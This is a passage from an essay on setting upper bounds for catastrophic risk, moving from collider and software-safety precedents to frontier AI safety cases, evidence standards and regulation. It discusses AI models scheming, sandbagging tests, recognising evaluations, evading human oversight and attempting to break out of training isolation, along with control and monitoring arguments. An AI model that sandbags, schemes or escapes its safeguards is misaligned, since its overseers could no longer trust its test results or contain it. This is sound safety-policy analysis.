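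Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk may well have been zero. People can easily forget this once they multiply the bound by the world's population. But the disqualification rule compares the bound with the limit, as Kent recommends, so the choice of limit matters. The 0.1% limit in the earlier examples would allow 8 million expected deaths if the catastrophe were human extinction. Kent starts from British rules on radioactive waste, which he reads as forbidding a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaled to the whole population, this gives a limit of about 10^−15 per year. He accepts that an experiment's benefits might justify a higher limit, but wants people to agree on limits beforehand and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

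Fears about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised similar questions a few years later. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times on Earth and 10^31 times across the visible universe. The weak point was again speed, because any tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by the LHC might stay and grow.

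They argue that, according to well-established theory, tiny black holes should evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, most would have an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of them by now. If they had no charge, very dense stars would still have stopped them, yet we still see those stars.

### When the argument itself is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. But at a conference, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety review, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40.

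Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we shouldn't take such a number at face value. As in the example of the food additive, we also have to allow for the chance that the assessment is wrong:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

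0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the report had claimed 10^−40 instead of one in a billion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic for many scientific arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

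The collider arguments had flaws too. The strangelet bound based on exploding stars takes about 30 steps to derive, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the derivation. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a different problem when RHIC had been running for five years. If colliders and cosmic rays did destroy planets, only people on lucky planets would be left to study the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a bound of less than one in a trillion per year.

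One objection to the formula is that a mistake could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues reply that there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so almost any other answer would be higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since we might be wrong about whether dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

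As with the food additive, the hardest number to defend is the probability of harm if the assessment is wrong. For black holes at the LHC, it might be far lower than 1 in 1,000, because a mistake in the safety review would remove one reason to think the collider was safe but wouldn't by itself be a reason to think it was dangerous. It is harder to argue that this probability is tiny for loss of control over AI, because many experts already consider that threat credible.

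The formula therefore sets a minimum for any upper bound on AI risk. The table shows how much a possible flaw in a safety case adds to the probability of catastrophe, even if the case would otherwise prove the risk is zero.

| Chance that the safety case is flawed | 1% risk if it is | 10% risk if it is | 50% risk if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
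| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Under a risk limit of 0.1%, a safety case with a 5% chance of being flawed is good enough only if the risk would be below 2% even with the flaw.

A second, independent argument can help a lot. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The black-hole review gets much of its strength from several layers of argument, each needed only if the one before it fails. But we have to be sure that the arguments are independent. Kent points out that the bounds from cosmic rays rely on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments, so one mistake could undermine both. Butler and Finelli had the same problem with separately written versions of a program.

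### Attempts to bound the risk from AI

Nature hasn't run frontier AI systems for billions of years, so nobody can copy the cosmic-ray argument directly. Researchers have tried other approaches.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish a probability stated in a claim from our confidence in the argument for that claim. "The chance of serious misuse is below 1%" is a claim about the system. If we are 95% confident in the argument for it, there is a 5% chance that the argument doesn't establish it. A developer can often be more confident in the argument for a weaker claim, such as that the chance is below 10%.

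They tested this on a small part of a safety case, which argued that an AI system couldn't help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Each component needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If each had only 95%, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70%.

A complete safety case would have many more components, and they expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgements about the future. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help. They leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require, so their work shows how demanding a bound would be but doesn't provide one. How much confidence a regulator should require is a separate question.

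In their 2026 trial, Barrett and colleagues tried to write a safety case whose main claim was a numerical bound. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI system to write some of the robots' software. The claim was that the system had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Harm was unacceptable if it cost more than $10 million, killed anyone or injured more than one person.

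The team divided this allowance among the possible causes: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes by the AI, and the remaining 1 in 40,000 for scheming by the AI. They concentrated on scheming and planned several layers of protection, including independent checks of all the code and physical limits on the robots that no software could override.

Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other computer systems, but the draft allows 1 in 40,000 for the code alone, which leaves nothing for the other systems. The team also hadn't derived the overall target of 1 in 10,000 from anything or assessed their confidence in it. Most of the evidence for the new protections was still "to be gathered". The team ended up changing the decision from whether to use the AI system to whether to pay for more work on the protections.

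The trial therefore didn't show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, but it did show that writing down a precise claim can reveal what is missing, and that a developer can gain assurance from the equipment around an AI system as well as from the system itself. RobotCorp could hardly have established its claim by testing alone, because by the rule of three it would need 30,000 three-month deployments, or 7,500 years of use, without any unacceptable harm.

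*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes checking an AI system's actions one at a time. A separate guard assigns a weight to each of many theories of how the world works and updates the weights as data come in. Before the AI acts, the guard finds the still-plausible theory that predicts the most harm, and blocks the action if the predicted harm is above a set limit.

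The guard has to keep the true theory without necessarily identifying it. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight w. For any small number δ, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that its weight never falls below δ × w as data come in. If the true theory starts at 1% and δ is 5%, the cutoff is 0.05%. A guard that keeps every theory at or above that cutoff has at least a 95% chance of never losing the true one.

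This is a real upper bound, but it depends on strong assumptions. The true theory has to be on the list from the start, so harms that nobody has imagined are still a problem. Someone has to define harm precisely, and no computer could consider every plausible theory about the world, so a real guard would have to approximate. Greater confidence also makes the guard less useful. Reducing δ to 0.1% lowers the cutoff to 0.001%, so the guard has to consider more far-fetched theories and will block more harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues proved a mathematical result and listed the problems that remain before anyone could build a practical guard.

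In May 2025, Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that they would lose control of it. He named this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb when some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

Tegmark and three students had just published *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measures how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in a set of games, such as debates and hunts for hidden flaws in code. They used chess-style ratings to compare the systems. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, a gap at which the stronger player in chess would expect to score about 91%, supervision succeeded at most about 52% of the time. This is useful evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap grows, but it takes further assumptions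 to get from losing a debate game to losing control of a real system. Tegmark's own figure for the danger, about 90%, was a best estimate, not an upper bound.

There is also little evidence that the calculation Compton described was ever done. In a published interview from 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent looked for this calculation and couldn't find it. The physicists at Los Alamos had written a strong theoretical argument that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, but it contained no probability and no way to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". If AI companies answer Tegmark's call, regulators will need to see the argument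 behind each number.

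## Requiring stronger evidence as the possible harm grows

Attempts to bound the risk from AI have so far relied on strong assumptions or have not produced a defensible number. On an intermediate view, that shouldn't by itself disqualify a system. A developer without a number can still argue from other evidence that its system is safe, but the worse a failure could be, the stronger that evidence has to be.

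### Deriving the standard

Suppose releasing an AI system brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it isn't, and refusing it brings neither. If p is the probability of harm, releasing the system is better than refusing it when

(1 − p)B − pL > 0

which we can rearrange to

p < B/(B + L)

Put another way, the odds that the system is safe must exceed L to B. If the harm from a failure would be 1,000 times the system's benefit, those odds must exceed 1,000 to 1.

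| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable probability of harm | Required confidence in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | about 91% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

This standard can be stricter than the disqualification rule. The 0.1% limit in the earlier examples is about right when the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, too strict when the loss is smaller, and too lax when it is larger.

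As L grows, the two approaches converge. Suppose the strongest evidence anyone can produce shows that p is at most 0.05%. No developer could then justify a system if the harm from its failure would be more than 1,999 times its benefit, so we would refuse every such system, as under the disqualification rule. If L is infinite, the acceptable probability is zero, and any upper bound above zero is too high. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule of Peterson's with this effect, which rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level.

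The formula assumes that refusing the system does no harm. If refusal has an expected harm of C, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead, the threshold rises to (B + C)/(B + L). The formula also assumes that we care only about averages. Someone who squares the probability of the better outcome, as in Buchak's method, would accept only about half as much risk when L is large.

### Rudner on the cost of error

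The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument for this kind of standard in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this judgement should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists can't avoid making value judgements. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

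Richard Jeffrey, his main critic, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This seems sensible when the same finding has several uses. One company might want an AI model to sort holiday photos and another to run a power station, so a tester who declared it "safe" would be applying one threshold to both.

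Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that 2% is the right figure, and that could be a harmful mistake too. Jeffrey's division of labour is also hard to apply to loss of control over AI, because it requires the scientist to have a probability to report.

According to Steel, the most common objection to Rudner's argument is that it relies on the outdated, behaviourist idea that accepting a hypothesis means acting as if it were true. The objection may be a problem for a theory of science, but it matters much less for a regulator, who is deciding whether to act.

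Under the severity-scaled standard, we can weigh evidence in the ordinary way and still require more of it before taking a bigger risk. The standard also differs in this way from a more dubious kind of precaution that gives evidence of danger more weight than equally good evidence of safety. Critics cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that this unequal weighting would distort our beliefs over time.

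### How engineers grade their evidence

Engineers already do something similar. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that operates continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours.

Aviation has a separate system for software, set out in the standard DO-178C. Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and the answer determines how many objectives its developers have to meet. Someone independent has to check the work on some of these objectives.

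| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for that effect, per flight-hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | minor | no calculation required | 26 | 2 |
| E | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities apply to the effect on the aircraft. DO-178C requires developers to do more thorough work at the higher levels, but it doesn't assign a failure rate to the software itself. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

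Aircraft software certification is probably the best precedent for the intermediate view. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish very low failure rates for software, yet regulators let passengers fly on aircraft that depend on it. If regulators had insisted on a demonstrated failure rate, they would have had to ground a very safe form of transport.

But aviation regulators can also learn from accidents, because investigators find out why a plane crashed and everyone else benefits from what they learn. Decades of flying have given people good reason to trust this process. Frontier AI has no such record, and an accident that caused human extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

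The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, grades a hazard by three factors: how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily they could control the car. A hazard gets the highest grade, D, only if it has the worst rating on all three. Improving any one rating by a step lowers the grade to C.

### Which arguments suit which AI systems

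In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues divided the arguments an AI developer could use in a safety case into four types. They expected developers to move from one type to the next as their systems became more capable.

| Type of argument | What the developer claims | Where it fits | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | the system couldn't cause a catastrophe if it tried | weaker systems | testers miss an ability |
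| Control | the system might be dangerous, but safeguards would stop it | systems that people can still contain | the system finds a gap in the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | the system could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | systems too capable to contain reliably | good behaviour in tests doesn't carry over to real use |
| Deference | trustworthy AI advisers judge the system safe | systems too complex for people to assess | the advisers are wrong or dishonest |

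This creates a problem for the severity-scaled standard. Developers know best how to make inability arguments, which work only for the systems that can do the least harm. As systems become more capable, the standard requires stronger evidence because the possible loss is greater, but developers have to rely on arguments that are harder to support.

The right argument can also change during a single project. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the question of whether a system is "safe enough" to both development, including training, and deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies more on isolating and monitoring a model during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. Alignment matters more as the company gives the model wider access. OpenAI adds that the Hugging Face attack showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

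### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to scheme. They examined how well the argument, which set the bar for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, meets the standards of other safety-critical industries. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

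The reviewers began by asking how strong the evidence needed to be. Google DeepMind hadn't published an answer, so they made their own assessment using the three factors from the car industry:

- Severity was high, because the safety case was about severe harm.
- Exposure could be high too. The case covered "internal deployment", which might include all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees and their work on products such as Search and Android.
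- Controllability was uncertain, because the model might get round human oversight.

The reviewers concluded that the decision needed very rigorous evidence, which the safety case didn't provide. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They judged the evidence on situational awareness similarly. They also noted that Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

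The claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth was also doubtful. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties. But both accidents happened without any stealth and show that ordinary controls can let through a single very damaging change, so a scheming model might need less stealth than Google DeepMind assumed.

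None of this means that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to counter the developer's bias. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make its decision or had written it only as research. They praised the company for publishing an unusually clear argument and thought the argument's gaps were typical of the field.

Their most general criticism was that tests of a finished model aren't enough. Aviation and nuclear regulators also look at how a company works. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, takes a similar view. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant and thinks the problem is their culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

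### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

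In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing describes how the process would work. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member looks for weaknesses in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if it discovered a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

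Some of the guidelines address weaknesses that reviewers found in Google DeepMind's case. For example, developers would track how often a model recognises it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. But according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for using the model inside the company or releasing it.

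Like the disqualification rule, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The main difference is that senior leaders can approve a run without an upper bound on its risk if they find the rest of the evidence convincing. The decision then depends heavily on the judgement of people who all work for the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thinks the full list of measures would be a huge improvement on current practice but wouldn't be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

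Two months later, OpenAI suggested a plan closer to the graded levels in engineering. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The plan sets its levels by capability instead of severity of harm, which makes sense only if more capable systems can generally do more harm.

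### Is there a scale for the evidence?

A critic could say that this approach is empty without numbers, because no one can tell whether a developer's test results and expert opinions justify 91% confidence or 99.9%.

In principle, likelihood ratios can show how much more evidence we need as the possible loss grows. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if a system is safe as if it is unsafe. That result multiplies the odds of safety by ten. If we start from even odds, one such result is just enough to justify the risk when the loss is 10 times the benefit. We need three independent results when the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, and six when it is a million times. With weaker tests, whose results are only twice as likely if the system is safe, we need 4, 10 and 20 results for the same three losses.

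The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case considered this method but decided not to publish ratios. The numbers would have been very subjective, many of the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The reviewers instead used labels such as "moderate" and "weak" confirmation. This is honest, but two people can agree that evidence is weak and still disagree about whether it justifies a release.

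Measuring capability is also difficult. OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

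A defender can point out that aviation engineers don't convert their 71 objectives into a probability. They agreed on a list, and an inspector can check whether a developer has met it. AI developers and regulators could do the same. A shared list would at least make decisions more consistent and make it harder to relax the requirements for a favoured project. But people in aviation learned from experience that their top grade was strict enough, and a list alone wouldn't show that for AI.

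### What if we don't know how bad a failure would be?

The standard also depends on L, which may be as uncertain as p. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticizes AI companies for setting numerical thresholds for catastrophe without rigorous justification. Google DeepMind has said that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society decides, the company has to say what its safety case covers.

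If we could assign probabilities to the possible losses, we could use the average loss to decide how much evidence to require. But the requirement would then depend almost entirely on a small chance of an enormous loss, which is the scenario we understand least. Suppose the loss from a failure would probably be 10 times the benefit, but there is a 1% chance that it would be a million times the benefit. The average loss is about 10,000 times the benefit, so the highest acceptable probability of failure falls from 9% to about 0.01%.

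Without such probabilities, a regulator could grade a system by its worst credible failure, as aviation engineers do. The grade would then depend on the disputed question of which threats are credible. A frontier system would get the top grade if loss of control counts as credible, but otherwise it might need no more evidence than ordinary business software.

### When the top grade is out of reach

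For the most dangerous systems, developers may be unable to produce strong enough evidence, because an unsafe model could sandbag, or deliberately hide its dangerous capabilities during tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every safety test and pass them all. A perfect record is then at most 20 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, no matter how many tests we run. If we start from even odds, a perfect record can make us at most about 95% confident that the model is safe. This is enough if the loss is 10 times the benefit, but far from enough if it is 1,000 times.

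To do better, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from studying the model's internal workings. If no such evidence is available, we should refuse the system, as we would under the disqualification rule. The intermediate view therefore may not make approval any easier for the frontier AI systems people worry about most.

The developer can also reduce the harm a failure would cause. A car company can lower a hazard's grade by making the fault easier for drivers to control, and an AI company could limit what its system can access. Suppose limiting access cuts the possible loss from a million times the original benefit to 1,000 times, but also halves the benefit. The acceptable probability of harm rises from 0.0001% to about 0.05%, so the developer can justify using the system with much weaker evidence.

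OpenAI is trying something like this by training its frontier models without live internet access. The company has its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold. But the barriers reduce the possible loss only if they work, so the developer needs strong evidence that they do. This evidence may be easier to get than evidence about a model's intentions, because engineers design the barriers and can inspect every part. Getting it becomes harder as the models get better at finding flaws that the engineers missed.

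## How the rule can reward manufactured doubt

Regulators get much of their evidence about an AI system from people with a stake in the decision. Under the disqualification rule, opponents can stop a project by discrediting the developer's upper bound on the risk, without showing that the system is dangerous.

A little doubt may be enough to stop a project. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a safety case is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw adds 0.05% to the risk, which is under the 0.1% limit. If a rival persuades her that the chance of a flaw is 2%, it adds 0.2% and the project has to stop. Few people could say with confidence which estimate is right.

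### When a warning carries no information

Suppose it costs a company 2 to raise a doubt about a rival's system, and blocking that system is worth 50 to it. If raising the doubt is certain to get the system blocked, the company gains 48, whether or not the danger is real. Even a 5% chance of success is enough to justify trying, since 5% of 50 is 2.5, which is more than the cost of 2. A regulator who thought there was a 10% chance of danger before hearing the doubt should still think so afterwards, because the company would have raised it either way.

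She can learn more if she investigates. Suppose her staff accept 90% of warnings about real dangers and 20% of invented ones. When they accept a warning, the chance that the danger is real rises from 10% to about 33%. But an invented warning is still worth 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8 to the company, so it will keep inventing them. Inventing warnings becomes unprofitable only if her staff accept fewer than 4% of the invented ones.

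The incentive also depends on whose projects the doubt would stop. If the doubt applied equally to the company's own system, worth 60, raising it would leave the company 12 worse off. A leading AI company that warns about all frontier AI is in this position, unless the resulting rules hurt its rivals more.

### What the tobacco companies did

When regulators have to prove harm before they can act, producers are the ones who gain from doubt. The best-documented case is tobacco.

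*Social Studies of Science and denialism* dates the first solid evidence of the health risks of smoking to 1950. In December 1953, the heads of almost every major American cigarette manufacturer met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to fight the evidence through public relations, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*. The next year, six manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes it as a source of lucrative work for scientists willing to question the link between smoking and disease.

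The companies' own papers show that they wanted this doubt. A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains a famous passage that begins "Doubt is our product." In a 1972 memo reproduced by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described a nearly twenty-year-old strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" while calling for more research as the only way to settle the question.

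Outsiders learned about this much later, after someone leaked a few thousand documents in 1994 and a legal settlement with 46 states released millions more in 1998 (Smith and McDaniel, *The Policy Dystopia Model*, 2016). The documents showed that the tobacco industry had paid researchers and created its own organisations and journals. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used some of the leaked documents to examine how the industry's lawyers helped choose scientific projects.

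The epidemiologist David Michaels described the wider pattern in a 2008 book. Gilbert (2009), reviewing the book in *Doubt Is Their Product*, says that business interests press for every uncertainty to be explored before governments act, "demanding proof rather than precaution". *The science of spin* gives other examples, including asbestos companies and mesothelioma, drug companies and opioid addiction, and the National Football League and brain injuries.

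Manufacturing doubt about the link between smoking and cancer would have backfired if cigarette makers had needed to put a credible upper bound on the risk, because an unresolved controversy would have left them without one. They would instead have had a reason to make the evidence seem more certain than it was.

### Which mistakes each burden of proof invites

| | Regulator must prove harm | Developer must bound the risk |
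|---|---|---|
| Who gains from doubt | the developer | rivals and other opponents |
| Who gains from false confidence | rivals and other opponents, who can overstate the proof of harm | the developer, which can overstate the proof of safety |
| Likely mistake | a harmful system stays in use | a harmless system is blocked, or a dangerous one passes on a false bound |

The developer knows most about its own system, so it matters who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to prove harm, the developer can keep quiet. The disqualification rule has an advantage here because it makes the developer bound the risk, which requires showing at least some evidence.

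But the developer may be able to choose which results to publish. Suppose the limit is 0.1% per trial and the system's true failure rate is just above it. The system has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer runs 20 separate batches of 3,000 trials, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures. The developer can publish that batch, apply the rule of three and claim an upper bound of 0.1%. That bound would look precise and be based on real trials, but it would be false.

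### Precaution as trade protection

Exporters have long suspected governments of using precaution to keep out foreign goods. Two disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) tested whether the European Communities (EC), which represented the European Union in trade, had done this. WTO members generally have to base food-safety restrictions on a risk assessment.

The first dispute was about an EC ban on meat from animals treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and in August 1997 a WTO panel found that the ban broke three provisions of the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The EC appealed, arguing that precaution had become a general rule of international law.

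In its 1998 report, the WTO Appellate Body declined to decide whether that was true. It held that, either way, precaution couldn't override the duty to base the ban on a risk assessment. But it also told panels to remember that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when damage to health may be irreversible. The European Commission pointed out that the Appellate Body had reversed the panel's other two conclusions, including that the ban led to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The EC therefore lost because of its risk assessment, not because of protectionism. In 2008, the Appellate Body also reversed findings against the measure the EU had adopted in response, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008).

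When there isn't enough scientific evidence, a separate provision of the agreement lets a government restrict a product provisionally, but the government has to look for more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The EC chose not to rely on this provision for hormones.

In the second dispute, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EC had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The EC denied having a moratorium, but the panel found that it had applied one from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the moratorium as a political decision to give no more approvals until stricter rules were in place.

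The panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a page from the US Trade Representative's office. But it rejected the claims that the moratorium broke the rules on risk assessment and on disguised trade restrictions. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the panel considered the moratorium a decision to delay approvals, not a food-safety measure. The panel also considered bans by individual European countries, and saw no sign that there was too little evidence to assess the risks of those products. It did not decide whether modified crops are safe, as CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* notes.

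Neither ruling established whether Europe was trying to protect its farmers. The judges could decide both cases without knowing, because they could check whether a government had assessed the risk and how long it had taken. An AI regulator could do the same when a warning comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. The provision for insufficient evidence also requires those who impose a restriction to help resolve the uncertainty, which the disqualification rule does not.

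### Do leading AI companies exaggerate the danger?

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for binding limits on their own industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits on using AI to build more powerful AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies want rules that suit them. He argued that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses with many small custom models can't.

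Others have made similar accusations. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the top companies were protecting their market from competitors and "using the safety as the reason". John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times, in *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was mainly public relations, meant to make its technology look powerful and worth investing in. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the warnings come as cheaper Chinese models erode the American companies' lead. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, goes further and accuses corporations of orchestrating a panic.

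Sacks, Rolfes and Thickstun base their argument on what the companies stand to gain. Such a gain is a reason for suspicion, but much weaker evidence than an internal memo like Panzer's.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" ten months before he started OpenAI. Alexander also points to worried researchers outside the companies, and to employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who, when he left OpenAI, risked $2 million in equity by refusing to promise not to criticise it.

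This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks. He objects to the effect of the rules, and someone who sincerely fears AI can still prefer a law that favours his own company.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would regulate only developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up would be exempt, so Sacks's objection has little force against this version. But Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, which could bring in smaller companies. OpenAI's proposal gives more grounds for concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies how federal law would override state laws in far more detail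 than how to measure or assess the risk.

The companies have also slowed some of their own work. Amodei says Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. A warning is better evidence when the company gives something up to act on it. But outsiders can't tell how much money these delays cost, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for caution may be valuable.

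### Do AI companies play the danger down?

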